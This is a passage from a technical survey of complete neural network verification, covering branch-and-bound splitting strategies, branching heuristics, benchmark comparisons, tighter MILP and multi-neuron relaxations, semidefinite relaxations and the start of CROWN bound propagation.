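At the root, the true minimum could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With neuron 1 inactive, the margin is 2.5 − z₂, and z₂ is at most 2, so the bound rises to 0.5. With neuron 1 active, z₁ equals x₁ + x₂, but the triangle of neuron 2 still allows z₂ = 1 at (1, 1), where its true value is 0. The bound stays at −0.5 until a second split removes that triangle. All three discarded cases have a lower bound of 0.5, and the network reaches a margin of 0.5 at (1, 1), so the worst-case margin is 0.5.

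Checking the four combinations of phases directly would have taken only four linear programs, so branch and bound saves no work here. It helps in larger networks. With 300 unstable ReLUs, discarding a case after 20 splits rules out 2²⁸⁰ combinations at once.

When ε = 1.5, the search ends at the root. The relaxed minimum of −2 occurs on the edge x₁ = 1.5. The true margin there is −0.5, so line 6 returns a counterexample after one linear program.

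### Splitting the input region instead

A verifier can also split the input ball. With the largest-change norm, the ball is a box, and line 7 halves the range of one input coordinate. This is simple to program and never produces an empty part, whereas fixing phases can produce combinations that no input satisfies.

But the proof that the search ends no longer applies, because even a small box can contain points on both sides of the boundary where a neuron changes phase. Termination now depends on the relaxation becoming more accurate as the boxes shrink. The upper edge of a triangle is never more than (u − l)/4 above the true ReLU, and l and u move closer together as the box gets smaller. If the worst-case margin is positive, every sufficiently small box therefore has a positive lower bound, and the search ends. If the margin is negative, every point in a small enough box around the worst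 input is a counterexample, and a search that always takes the box with the smallest lower bound next will reach such a box. If the margin is zero, the search may never end unless it has a tolerance.

In the example with ε = 1, halving the range of x₁ gives lower bounds of 1.17 for the left half and −0.17 for the right. Verifying the right half takes two more rounds of halving, bringing the total to nine linear programs instead of five. The smallest bound among the discarded boxes is 0.17, which proves robustness but does not show that the minimum is 0.5. Starting with x₂ would take eleven linear programs.

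These figures depend on recomputing l and u for every box. With the original limits of −2 and 2, any box that contains (1, 0) has a bound of −0.5 or lower, because both triangles allow z = 1.5 at that point. Halving would then never finish, but ReLU splitting remains complete with the original limits.

Input splitting has the advantage of working with any activation function. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting on activations gives a complete verifier for piecewise linear functions such as the leaky ReLU, which replaces the flat part of the ReLU with a small slope. For smooth functions such as tanh, splitting on activations tightens the bounds but does not give a complete verifier.

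The choice between splitting the input region and splitting ReLUs usually depends on the number of inputs. An aircraft network has five inputs, so a few cuts make every range much smaller. For a neuron that weights 784 pixels equally, halving one pixel's range shrinks the range of ẑ by only 0.06 per cent. ReLU splitting is therefore the better choice for images, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) also describes it as far more efficient than cutting a high-dimensional input region.

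### What each choice costs

The verifier can compute an upper bound quickly by running the network on one input. In 2018 Bunel and colleagues sampled random points in each subproblem. The 2020 paper also uses the input x at which the relaxation has its minimum, as in line 6 above. A verifier can also get an upper bound by running an attack such as projected gradient descent. When only the sign of the minimum matters, a negative upper bound ends the search immediately, though a positive one does not help discard any subproblems. Planet, by contrast, reports a counterexample only after assigning every phase, and it found none in the aircraft tests described below.

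The search order matters mainly when a counterexample exists. If the network is robust, the verifier has to discard every subproblem, so with a fixed branching rule the order doesn't change how many there are. Bunel and colleagues take the subproblem with the smallest lower bound first. Research on search order continues, for example in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025).

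Recomputing the limits l and u after a split takes much more time than keeping the old ones. Planet computes its linear approximation once and then only adds phase constraints. Bunel and colleagues rebuild the approximation for every subproblem, solving up to two linear programs per neuron. When they shrank a region around the worst point of an aircraft network, rebuilding gave much higher lower bounds than keeping the old limits, and the difference was larger for deep networks than shallow ones.

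The following averages come from 20 of the aircraft properties. BaB halves the longest side of the input box, BaBSB uses quick bounds to choose which side to halve, and reluBaB splits the first unstable ReLU. All three recompute every limit. MIPplanet is Bunel and colleagues' own MILP verifier, which uses limits from Planet's relaxation.

| Verifier | Mean time per subproblem |
|---|---|
| BaB | 2.11 s |
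| BaBSB | 1.81 s |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s |
| Planet | 0.0015 s |

At these rates, BaBSB can examine about 4,000 subproblems in two hours, and Planet can examine almost five million. BaBSB still solved far more of the aircraft properties, because its tighter bounds let it discard subproblems much earlier.

### Choosing what to split

A good choice of which neuron to split can settle half the problem immediately. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a toy network in which splitting one neuron proves the half where it is inactive safe. Splitting another neuron only establishes which of two inputs is larger, and leaves both halves unresolved.

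The most thorough rule, strong branching, tries every possible split and keeps the one that raises the bound most. It needs few subproblems, but each decision takes far too long when there are thousands of unstable neurons. BaBSB makes this practical for input splits by replacing the linear programs with a much faster but looser bound by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. For each coordinate, it computes this bound for both halves and records the lower value, then splits the coordinate with the highest recorded value. In the two-neuron example the coordinates tie, since the worse half has a bound of −0.17 for either one. The 2020 paper mentions using the better half instead, which in this example would select x₁, the choice that leads to the smaller tree.

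For an image of 784 pixels, BaBSB would need 1,568 of these bounds per decision. The 2020 paper therefore introduces BaBSR, which splits ReLUs and scores all of them in a single pass back through the network. Let b be the constant in a neuron's affine step, and let w be the rate at which the margin falls as the neuron's output z rises, according to a linear approximation of the later layers. The score is

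```
r = u / (u − l)

score = | min( r·w·b , (r − 1)·w·b )  −  r·l·max(w, 0) |
```

The formula estimates how much a split would raise Wong and Kolter's bound, which replaces an unstable ReLU with a straight line of slope r. If w is positive, the line is the upper edge of the triangle, z = rẑ − r·l. Its constant −r·l lowers the bound by −r·l·w. A split recovers this amount, which is the last term of the score. A split also changes the slope from r to 0 if the neuron is inactive or to 1 if it is active. This changes the contribution of b by r·w·b or (r − 1)·w·b, and the score takes the smaller of the two.

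If b is zero and w is positive, the score is w times the height of the triangle at ẑ = 0. With w = 1, a neuron with limits −2 and 2 scores 1, while one with limits −0.1 and 2 scores only 0.095, because its triangle is already thin.

The score leaves out the new slope's effect on all earlier layers. Computing that effect would take a separate backward pass for each case. In the worked example, both neurons score 1. Splitting neuron 1 raises the bound by 1 in the inactive case, but in the active case the steeper slope cancels the whole gain and the bound stays at −0.5. The estimate can be wrong even for two neurons, but a rule for choosing splits only has to rank the candidates well.

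BaBSR has two further rules for when the score is unreliable. It avoids splitting neurons in convolutional layers whose weights are mostly zero until all the other scores are small, because those splits seldom helped. Once all the scores are close to zero, it picks neurons at random, with a preference for the other layers. After each split, it updates the limits with interval arithmetic or Wong and Kolter's method, whichever gives tighter limits, and solves one linear program for the final bound.

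Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second network to imitate strong branching, which roughly halved both the number of branches and the time taken compared with the best hand-designed rule. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the current branching rule in the verifier α,β-CROWN still uses the original score to select candidates, then tries out a split on each.

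### The aircraft networks again

Bunel and colleagues ran the first experimental comparison of these verifiers in 2018. They limited each verifier to two hours on one processor core and 20 gigabytes of memory per property. A false property counted as solved only if the verifier returned a valid counterexample.

Reluplex, the best of the earlier methods, solved 79.26 per cent of the 188 properties of the aircraft networks within two hours. BaBSB solved 98.40 per cent (185 properties) within one hour, and reached 79.26 per cent in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

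Some of that speed-up may come from the solver. Reluplex and Planet used the free solver GLPK, while all the other methods used Gurobi, which may be faster. The 2020 paper warns about this difference. The difference also weakens the comparison between reluBaB and Planet, which split ReLUs in the same way and use the same triangle relaxation. Bunel and colleagues attribute reluBaB's much better results to recomputing the limits, but the solver may also have contributed.

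BaB and BaBSB differ only in their branching rule, so the effect of that rule is clearer. BaBSB uses quick bounds to choose which coordinate to split, and this reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of ten. Without such a rule, splitting inputs (BaB) and splitting ReLUs (reluBaB) performed about equally well.

The methods ranked differently on Ehlers's collision network. Most solved all 500 properties in about ten seconds, with Reluplex, Planet and MIPplanet among the fastest, while reluBaB was much slower. This network is shallow, so computing tighter bounds took more time than it saved in branching.

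Repeated halving of the radius left many of the collision properties very close to the border between true and false, so they test accuracy more than speed. One referee estimated that Gurobi, given the ReLU equations directly, returned invalid counterexamples for about 12 per cent of them. The referee called such an error rate unheard of and suspected that the encoding was at fault. Bunel and colleagues traced similar errors in their MILP variants to searches that stopped at any solution with a margin of zero. With large big-M constants, such a solution may not correspond to a real counterexample. MIPplanet instead minimises the margin and stops only at a negative value, and it solved all 500 properties correctly.

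Another referee criticised the paper for testing few of the branching rules already known from integer programming. The 2018 results therefore show that a good branching rule matters a great deal, but not that BaBSB's rule is the best available.

### Images and artificial networks

The 2020 paper added tests on image classifiers, where the methods that did best on the aircraft test failed. These tests used an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with Wong and Kolter's method, and a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs. The time limit was one hour per property.

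| Benchmark | Properties | Inputs | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision network | 500 | 6 | several, including Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet |
| Aircraft networks | 188 | 5 | BaBSB |
| Reduced MNIST network, ε from 0.11 to 0.14 | 1,200 | 784 | BaBSR, but MIPplanet on the hardest |
| Full MNIST network, ε from 0.14 to 0.175 | 1,000 | 784 | BaBSR |
| TwinStream | 81 | 5 to 25 | MIPplanet |

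In a preliminary round on properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB solved none in that time. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet. reluBaB failed because recomputing all the limits can require more than 2,000 linear programs for a single subproblem, and each one takes 0.17 seconds for the reduced network. Only BaBSR and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, could compete with MIPplanet and went on to the full test.

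On the full network, BaBSR clearly beat MIPplanet, especially at finding counterexamples. On the reduced network, it was much faster on easy properties but lost its lead as they became harder. The 2020 paper suggests that the score becomes less accurate after many splits. This would also explain the better results on the full network, where each linear program takes more than two seconds, so fewer than 1,800 can be solved in an hour, compared with about 21,000 on the reduced network. No experiment tested this explanation directly.

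MIPplanet was also weaker than the best MILP verifier of the time. To make the comparison fair, it used the same quickly computed limits as BaBSR, without the progressive tightening that made MIPVerify fast. BaBSR's win therefore shows the value of its search when both verifiers use equally loose limits, but not how it would have compared with MIPVerify.

TwinStream is an artificial benchmark designed to make verification difficult. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller random network, subtracts one output from the other and adds a positive constant. The output is always that constant, so every property holds. But a relaxation treats the copies' neurons separately, so it does not capture the cancellation. Fixing one neuron's phase also fixes its twin's, but BaBSR's score does not account for this. MIPplanet performed best, and the input-splitting methods performed worst.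 BaBSRL, a variant of BaBSR that recomputes one layer's limits with linear programs, did better than BaBSR and reluBaB. Reluplex reported counterexamples to several properties, although none exist.

Bunel and colleagues also trained 27 small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, varying one feature at a time to study what makes a property hard to verify. In the 2018 tests, no method solved more than half of these problems. More inputs, wider layers and a worst-case margin close to zero all increased the running time. Nearly all the methods slowed down on the same problems, which suggests that the problems themselves are hard, though 27 networks are a small sample.

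The 2020 paper calls solving the linear programs the main bottleneck for branch and bound on large networks. It proposes a solver that uses the networks' layered structure and graphics processors to compute tighter limits. It also suggests relaxations that constrain several ReLUs jointly, which would leave fewer cases to split.

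## From 2018: tighter constraints that reduce branching

With a tighter relaxation, a branch-and-bound verifier splits fewer cases, but each one usually takes longer. By 2019 most verifiers used the triangle relaxation or something looser, and it was unclear how much they could still improve by using the triangle relaxation better.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues considered every method that relaxes each ReLU separately and uses only the limits l and u on its ẑ. The best bound any of these methods can give is the minimum of a linear program with a triangle for every unstable neuron. This limit applies to bound propagation, which passes linear inequalities through the layers without a linear programming solver. It also applies to the multiplier method of Dvijotham and colleagues, which keeps the exact ReLU equations in its subproblems but only matches the triangle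 bound even with the best multipliers. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

They then computed the limit for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they solved two linear programs per hidden neuron, layer by layer, to get l and u, and then one more per rival class. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The true errors come from MIPVerify with a time limit of one hour per image. The last two columns give the share of test images that each relaxation failed to certify.

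| Training | ε | True error | Best use of triangles | Wong and Kolter's quick bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacks | 0.05 | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

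For the network trained on attacks with ε = 0.1, at least 27 per cent of the test images are robust but cannot be proved robust with the triangle relaxation. This share is small only for the certified networks, which were trained to minimise a bound of the same kind.

Salman and colleagues also compared robust radii. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack training, attacks found radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the triangles could certify. This comparison is weaker because it covers only ten images per dataset and an attack can overestimate the true radius.

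The result shows that neither a better solver nor a better choice of lines around each ReLU can close the gap. The remaining options are to split neurons into cases, to relax a ReLU together with the inputs that feed it, or to relax several ReLUs jointly.

### A neuron together with its inputs

The triangle limits z using only the value of ẑ, not the input that produced it. For the two-neuron classifier of the first section with ε = 1, it allows z₁ = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), where ẑ₁ = 1. These values are a weighted average of the true values at two other inputs, with weight 3/4 on (1, 1), where ẑ₁ and z₁ are both 2, and 1/4 on (−1, −1), where ẑ₁ is −2 and z₁ is 0. But the same average of the inputs is (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 0). Since no input has x₁ above 1, an average that equals (1, 0) can only use inputs with x₁ = 1. There z₁ = 1 + x₂, and x₂ must average to 0, so z₁ must average to 1.

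*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) used this information to improve the MILP encoding. It calls an encoding ideal if all the binary variables are 0 or 1 at every corner of the encoding's linear programming relaxation. The relaxation then contains only true solutions and averages of them, so minimising a linear function over it needs no branching.

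The big-M encoding is ideal if its only variables are ẑ, z and δ, but not once the neuron's inputs are included. In the example, its relaxation has a corner at (1, −1) with δ₁ = ½ and z₁ = 1, although the true z₁ there is 0. The error can grow with the number of inputs. For a neuron that sums 784 inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1, setting half to 0.1 and half to −0.1 gives ẑ = 0, but the relaxation allows z to reach 39.2.

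Integer programming already had a standard way to build an ideal encoding, by splitting every input of a neuron into one part for each phase. But this requires a separate copy of the inputs for each neuron, so a network with 784 inputs and two layers of 200 neurons would have about 198,000 continuous variables instead of 1,184.

Anderson and colleagues eliminated these copies. Suppose that ẑ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each input has a known range and the xᵢ are activations if the neuron lies in a deeper layer. Let loᵢ be the end of the range of xᵢ that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and hiᵢ the end that makes it largest. The ideal encoding keeps z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ and adds one inequality for every subset I of the inputs with non-zero weights:

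```
z  ≤   sum over i in I       of   wᵢ(xᵢ − loᵢ(1 − δ))
     + sum over i not in I   of   wᵢ·hiᵢ·δ
     + bδ
```

If δ = 1, every input contributes either wᵢxᵢ or wᵢ·hiᵢ, which is at least as large, so the right-hand side is at least ẑ. If δ = 0, every input contributes either wᵢ(xᵢ − loᵢ), which is never negative, or zero. The inequality therefore never excludes a true solution. With all inputs in I it becomes the big-M constraint z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − δ), and with none it becomes z ≤ uδ, where l and u come from interval arithmetic.

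A neuron with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ of these inequalities, and Anderson and colleagues proved that none of them is redundant. A solver can't store them all, but it needs only those that its current relaxed solution violates. Finding a violated inequality is called separation, and here it takes only one comparison per input. Each input contributes one of two terms to the right-hand side, independently of the others, so picking the smaller term for every input gives the strictest inequality. If the relaxed solution satisfies that inequality, it satisfies them all.

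### The two neurons again

For neuron 1 of the example with ε = 1, the four subsets give:

| Inputs in I | Inequality |
|---|---|
| none | z₁ ≤ 2δ₁ |
| x₁ | z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ |
| x₂ | z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ |
| both | z₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − δ₁) |

The solver starts with the big-M encoding, whose relaxed minimum of −0.5 occurs at (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5 and δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.75. For neuron 1, the term for x₁ is 1.25 if x₁ is in I and 0.75 if it is not. The term for x₂ is 0.25 if x₂ is in I and 0.75 if it is not. The smaller terms add up to 1, which is less than z₁ = 1.5, so this point violates the inequality with only x₂ in I, which is z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The same steps for neuron 2 give z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

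Adding the two inequalities gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, so the relaxed minimum rises to 0.5, the true minimum. The solver needs two linear programs and no branching, whereas branch and bound needed five. For any radius ε, the bound is 2.5 − 2ε, which is exact.

Most networks are less convenient than the example. Anderson and colleagues point out in the longer version of their paper that combining ideal encodings of single neurons may not give an ideal encoding of the network. Suppose a shortcut connection adds x₁ to the example's margin and the constant is 1.5, so the margin is 1.5 + x₁ − z₁ − z₂. Its true minimum on the same square is 0.5. At (0, 0), however, the inequalities for the separate neurons still allow z₁ = z₂ = 1, which gives −0.5, so the solver would have to branch again.

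### Solve times on MNIST

Anderson and colleagues tested the inequalities on two convolutional classifiers for MNIST, neither of which they had trained to be easy to verify. Each of the 100 problems per network combined a random test image with one random rival class. The smaller network has fewer than 800 hidden neurons and classifies 97.2 per cent of test images correctly. With ε = 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes, Gurobi produced these results, where the means are geometric:

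| Encoding | Mean time | Remaining gap between bounds | Times fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new inequalities | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 |
| Separate copies of the inputs | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 |

Big-M failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems with Gurobi's own cuts and all 100 without cuts. The new inequalities reduced the mean time by a factor of seven, which understates their advantage because the time limit cut off many of the slower runs.

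For the larger network, with about 3,600 hidden neurons and ε = 10/256, Anderson and colleagues compared only the bounds before any branching. These are upper bounds on how far the rival's score can exceed the correct score, so certifying robustness would require a bound below zero. Big-M without cuts gave 302 in 3 seconds. The new inequalities lowered this to 255 in 8 seconds, and Gurobi's own cuts lowered it to 247 but took more than ten minutes. With separate copies of the inputs, Gurobi could not solve the first linear program within 30 minutes.

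The special inequalities therefore give most of the improvement in the bound that general cuts give, in a small fraction of the time. But a bound of 255 is still far from a proof, and both sets of cuts removed less than a fifth of the distance to zero.

*Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extended this approach to staircase functions, piecewise linear functions whose non-flat pieces all have the same slope. These include the ReLU and the step functions of networks that store each activation in a few bits. For a neuron with n inputs and an activation function of k pieces, separation takes time proportional to n log n + max(k, n), hardly more than for a ReLU.

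### The same inequalities without binary variables

Bound propagation has no binary variables, so it cannot use inequalities that contain δ. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, therefore described the same convex region using only the neuron's inputs and its output. Let ℓ(I) be the value of ẑ when every input in I is at lo and every other input is at hi. The upper limits on z are

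```
z  ≤   sum over i in I   of   wᵢ(xᵢ − loᵢ)
     + ℓ(I)·(xₕ − loₕ) / (hiₕ − loₕ)
```

for every subset I and further input h such that ℓ(I) is not negative but moving h to its low end as well would make it negative. In the example, ℓ is 2 with neither input at its low end, 0 with one and −2 with both. I must therefore contain exactly one input, and the only inequalities for neuron 1 are z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

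To find the strictest inequality at a given point, an algorithm can sort the inputs by how far each lies along its range from lo to hi. It adds them to I in that order, starting with the input nearest lo, until the next would make ℓ negative. That next input becomes h. At (1, 0), x₂ is halfway along its range and x₁ is at the far end, so x₂ enters I, x₁ becomes h, and the result is again z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a version without full sorting takes linear time.

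They built two incomplete verifiers on these inequalities. OptC2V starts from the linear program with triangles and adds the most violated inequalities in three rounds. FastC2V uses bound propagation, which allows only one upper line per ReLU. It works backwards from the margin to find a bound and the input at which that bound occurs, then runs forwards from that input to get the relaxed activations. Wherever an activation violates one of the new inequalities, FastC2V replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality. It then computes a new bound with a second backward pass.

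The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified and its mean time per image. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly, a bound propagation method. kPoly, a verifier by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, constrains groups of neurons jointly. The last row counts the correctly classified images for which an attack failed, so no verifier can certify more.

| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | MNIST, small convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
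|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangles, linear program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 399 |
| Attack fails | 842 | 911 | 746 | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the full linear program with triangles on six of the seven networks tested, and took less time on all seven. It therefore overcomes the barrier using a single well-chosen line per neuron. On the MNIST networks in the table, however, even OptC2V failed to certify at least 300 images that no attack had broken.

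Whether these inequalities help a complete verifier depends on how often it computes a bound. FastC2V took 2 to 14 times as long as DeepPoly, and OptC2V took up to four times as long as the linear program. The extra time is worthwhile for a single bound at the start. In a search with thousands of subproblems, using the tighter bounds saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time spent on each one.

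### Encodings between big-M and ideal

In 2021 Calvin Tsay and colleagues proposed an intermediate encoding that fixes a moderate number of inequalities in advance. It divides a neuron's inputs into a few groups and treats each group's weighted sum as a single input. The ideal encoding for these sums has 2ᵏ upper limits for k groups, so a neuron with 784 inputs and four groups needs 16. A single group gives the big-M encoding, and one group per input gives the neuron's ideal encoding. Neuron 1 of the example has only two inputs, so these are the only two encodings it allows.

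How much a given number of groups helps depends on which inputs share a group. In the earlier example, the neuron adds up 784 inputs, half at 0.1 and half at −0.1. If one group contains all the high inputs and another all the low ones, each group's sum is at an end of its range and the encoding gives the exact value, z = 0. If each group contains equal numbers of high and low inputs, both sums are zero and the encoding still allows z = 39.2. The groups have to be chosen without knowing which inputs the adversary will raise. Tsay and colleagues group inputs with similar weights, since an adversary has similar reasons to move them.

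Groups also have an advantage over the ideal encoding, which treats a neuron's inputs as if they varied independently. This is false beyond the first layer. A verifier that computes limits for a whole group can account for the links between its members. For z₁ + z₂ in the example, this lowers the upper limit from 4 to 2. However, each such limit requires solving another optimisation problem, and every extra constraint slows the linear program at every node of the search. Tsay and colleagues found that encodings with a few groups outperformed the existing ones.

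### Constraints on groups of neurons

None of the encodings so far relates the outputs of different neurons directly. In the example, z₁ and z₂ satisfy

```
z₁ + z₂  ≤  1 + x₁
```

In the right-hand triangle of the square, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 1 + x₁. The other three parts can be checked the same way. The triangle relaxation gives only z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 + x₁. The joint inequality certifies the original classifier and gives the exact minimum of 0.5 for the version with the shortcut connection, where the ideal encoding of each neuron gave −0.5.

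Such an inequality exists only because ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ cannot both be large, which cannot be deduced from their separate bounds. A multi-neuron method must therefore bound combinations such as ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ and ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ before relaxing the group. The number of combinations and resulting inequalities grows exponentially with group size, so kPoly and similar verifiers use groups of only a few neurons.

A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add joint inequalities for only two or three neurons at a time. A pair has four relevant combinations of output signs, a group of three has 20, and a group of four would have 72. Shmuel and Katz score the unstable neurons with a modified branching rule and take the highest-scoring ones from a single layer. They use a branching rule because a neuron worth splitting is also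 likely to have a loose relaxation.

For each combination, the method fixes the slopes of an inequality and looks for the smallest valid constant. In the example, one such inequality is (z₁ − ẑ₁/2) + (z₂ − ẑ₂/2) ≤ t. The triangles give t = 2. The method then fixes both phases in each of the four possible ways, computes a constant for each case and keeps the largest. All four cases give 1, and since (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2 = x₁, the result is the joint inequality above.

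For two neurons, this takes as much work as checking every combination of phases. In a larger network, the verifier does it for one pair and can then use the inequality to tighten the bounds on many other neurons. Shmuel and Katz still found it too slow to repeat after every split, so in the verifier Marabou they run it only before the search starts and use DeepPoly to compute later bounds.

They tested this on 344 robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of just under four hours each. The comparison methods were Marabou with DeepPoly alone and a version that adds joint inequalities for groups in every layer:

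| Network | Queries | DeepPoly alone | A few neurons | Groups everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

Partial relaxation solved 301 queries, against 202 for DeepPoly alone and 94 for relaxing groups everywhere. About two thirds of its lead over DeepPoly comes from the network with eight layers of 100 neurons. Relaxing groups everywhere was too slow for most of the networks, but it was the only method to solve all the queries on the bilinear one, taking 6,485 seconds on average. So the extra inequalities are useful when there is time to compute them. All these networks are small, and Shmuel and Katz compared their method only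 with other versions of Marabou.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang took a different approach in 2018, which relates all pairs of neurons at once. They rewrote the ReLU equation z = max(ẑ, 0) as three conditions:

```
z ≥ 0        z ≥ ẑ        z(z − ẑ) = 0
```

The third constraint requires z to be either 0 or ẑ, and the first two require it to be the larger one. This formulation is exact and needs no binary variable, but it contains products of variables, which linear programming cannot handle.

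The relaxation gives every product its own entry in a matrix, which has one row and column each for the number 1, every input and every activation. All the conditions are linear in these entries. In a true solution, the entries are the pairwise products of a single list of numbers. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative "square" when computed from the entries. This condition is convex, and solvers can minimise a linear function under it in polynomial time.

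In the example with ε = 1, the minimum of this relaxation is 2.5 − 1 − √2, or about 0.086. This is below the true minimum of 0.5, but it is positive, so it certifies robustness where the triangles could not. The false solution that attains it has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 but an entry of 1 for the square of x₂. No single number is 0 and has a square of 1, but the averages of x₂ and its square over x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 are 0 and 1. The relaxation certifies every ε below about 1.036, compared with 0.833 for the triangles.

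Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can give a better bound than a semidefinite relaxation, for instance when a layer has only one neuron. They also saw no clear way to extend semidefinite relaxations to other non-linear functions such as max pooling.

The main difficulty with the semidefinite relaxation is its size. For 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the matrix has 1,785 rows and about 1.6 million distinct entries, whereas the linear program has 2,784 variables. After a split, a simplex solver can restart from the previous solution and often needs only a few more steps, but the usual semidefinite solvers benefit much less from a previous solution. The relaxation is therefore more useful for computing one strong bound than for bounding thousands of subproblems.

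### An exact convex problem that is still hard

Robin Brown and colleagues showed in 2022 that strengthening the condition on the matrix makes the relaxation exact. Their proof uses a theorem that Samuel Burer proved in 2009 for a broad class of problems with products and binary variables. They first rewrite the verification problem so that no variable can be negative, by shifting the inputs and adding a slack variable to each inequality. They then require the matrix to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices, each containing the pairwise products of a single list of non-negative numbers.

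Every allowed matrix is then an average of matrices that come from true solutions, apart from terms that cannot lower the objective. Since the objective is linear, at least one of the averaged matrices has an objective value no higher than the average's. The minimum is therefore the true worst-case margin for any ReLU network, without branching. In the example, it is 0.5.

The reformulated problem is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, but it is still NP-hard because the difficulty has moved from choosing phases to describing the allowed matrices. Convex optimisation is efficient only if there is a fast way to check whether a point is allowed and, if not, to find an inequality that excludes it. For the ideal encoding of a single neuron, this takes one comparison per input. For completely positive matrices, no fast check exists unless P = NP, because such a check would give a fast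 exact verifier.

It does offer a systematic way to build relaxations. A solver can check efficiently whether a matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries, and every completely positive matrix passes both tests. For matrices with up to four rows, passing both tests also guarantees that the matrix is completely positive. With five or more rows, some matrices pass without being completely positive, so the bound may again fall below the true minimum.

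## From 2020: branch and bound with fast bounds on graphics processors

By 2020, solving linear programs took up most of the time in branch and bound. Graphics processors do thousands of simple calculations at once, but they could not speed this up much because each step of the simplex method depends on the one before.

The search can discard a case as soon as any valid lower bound is positive, so it doesn't need the exact minimum of each relaxation. Several groups therefore replaced linear programming with bounds that need little more than the matrix multiplications used in network training, and computed them for hundreds of cases at a time.

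### Why any multiplier gives a valid bound

The fast bounds rely on duality, which turns a constraint into a term of the objective. Suppose one wants the minimum of f(x) over the inputs in a box that also satisfy g(x) ≤ 0. Choose any number β ≥ 0, called a multiplier, drop the constraint, and minimise

```
f(x) + β·g(x)
```

over the whole box. At every input that satisfies the constraint, β·g(x) is zero or negative, so the new objective is no higher than f(x). Its minimum over the box is therefore a lower bound on the constrained minimum. This fact is called weak duality.

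A badly chosen multiplier makes the bound loose but still valid. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest bound. If a linear program has a solution, the best multipliers give its minimum exactly. An equality constraint works the same way, except that its multiplier can have either sign. Dvijotham and colleagues used such multipliers for the layer equations.

Duality also lets a verifier stop early, because adjusting the multipliers gives a valid lower bound after every step, while gradually lowering the objective gives one only at the minimum.

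### Passing a linear bound backwards

CROWN, which Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published in 2018, is the bound propagation method behind most of these verifiers. It starts from the margin, written as a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations, and works back to the input:

1. Replace each activation z with a straight line in ẑ. If z has a negative coefficient, use a line above the ReLU, and if it has a positive one, use a line below. Either choice can only lower the margin. A stable ReLU is already a line and needs no approximation.
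2. Replace each ẑ with its weighted sum of the previous layer's activations.
3. Repeat until only the input x is left.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the ball, using the formula from the first section.

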